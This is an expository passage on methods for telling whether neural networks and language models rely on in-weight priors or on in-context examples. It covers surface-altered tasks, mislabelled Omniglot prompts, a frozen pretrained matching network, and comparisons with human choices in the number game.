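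A simple way to check whether a model relies on familiar details is to change the surface of a task but keep its structure, for instance by assigning new symbols to the colours or using new invented words in an instruction. If the model's score falls sharply, it was relying on those details. People need to take the altered test too, since they may also find strange symbols harder.

Another method uses examples that can contradict earlier experience. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) gives every Omniglot character a label of 0 or 1, which a network can store in its weights. The prompt then shows two labelled characters, including the one the network must label. If the prompt mislabels that character, a network that copies the prompt and one that relies on its weights give opposite answers. Accuracy on correctly labelled prompts does not distinguish the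 two networks, because both give the same answer.

Researchers can also control the earlier data. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a network first learned to find matching items in sequences of artificial numbers. The researchers then froze its main layers and trained only new input and output layers on Omniglot. The network learned to classify characters from examples in its prompt, although its main layers were never trained on characters. This is evidence against pure coverage, but it doesn't show a human-like prior. The network had a reusable mechanism for matching, much as Goodale and colleagues' networks seemed to have reusable counters, and another network had already converted the images into useful features.

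Something similar may explain how large language models handle compositional instructions. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that these models can generalise compositionally from examples in a prompt, without special training on such tasks. It describes the reason as unclear, but suggests that predicting varied text may itself act as a kind of meta-learning.

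Tasks without a right answer are the best test of whether a prior is human-like, because practice at finding correct answers gives a model no particular reason to share people's preferences among acceptable ones. Two such tasks are the number game and following the instructions that Lake and Baroni gave without examples. In the number game, recent models sometimes all chose a mathematical rule where most people chose something else, which is evidence against a close match, at least for those examples. The test requires new materials, because a model may have read published descriptions of how people answered the old ones.
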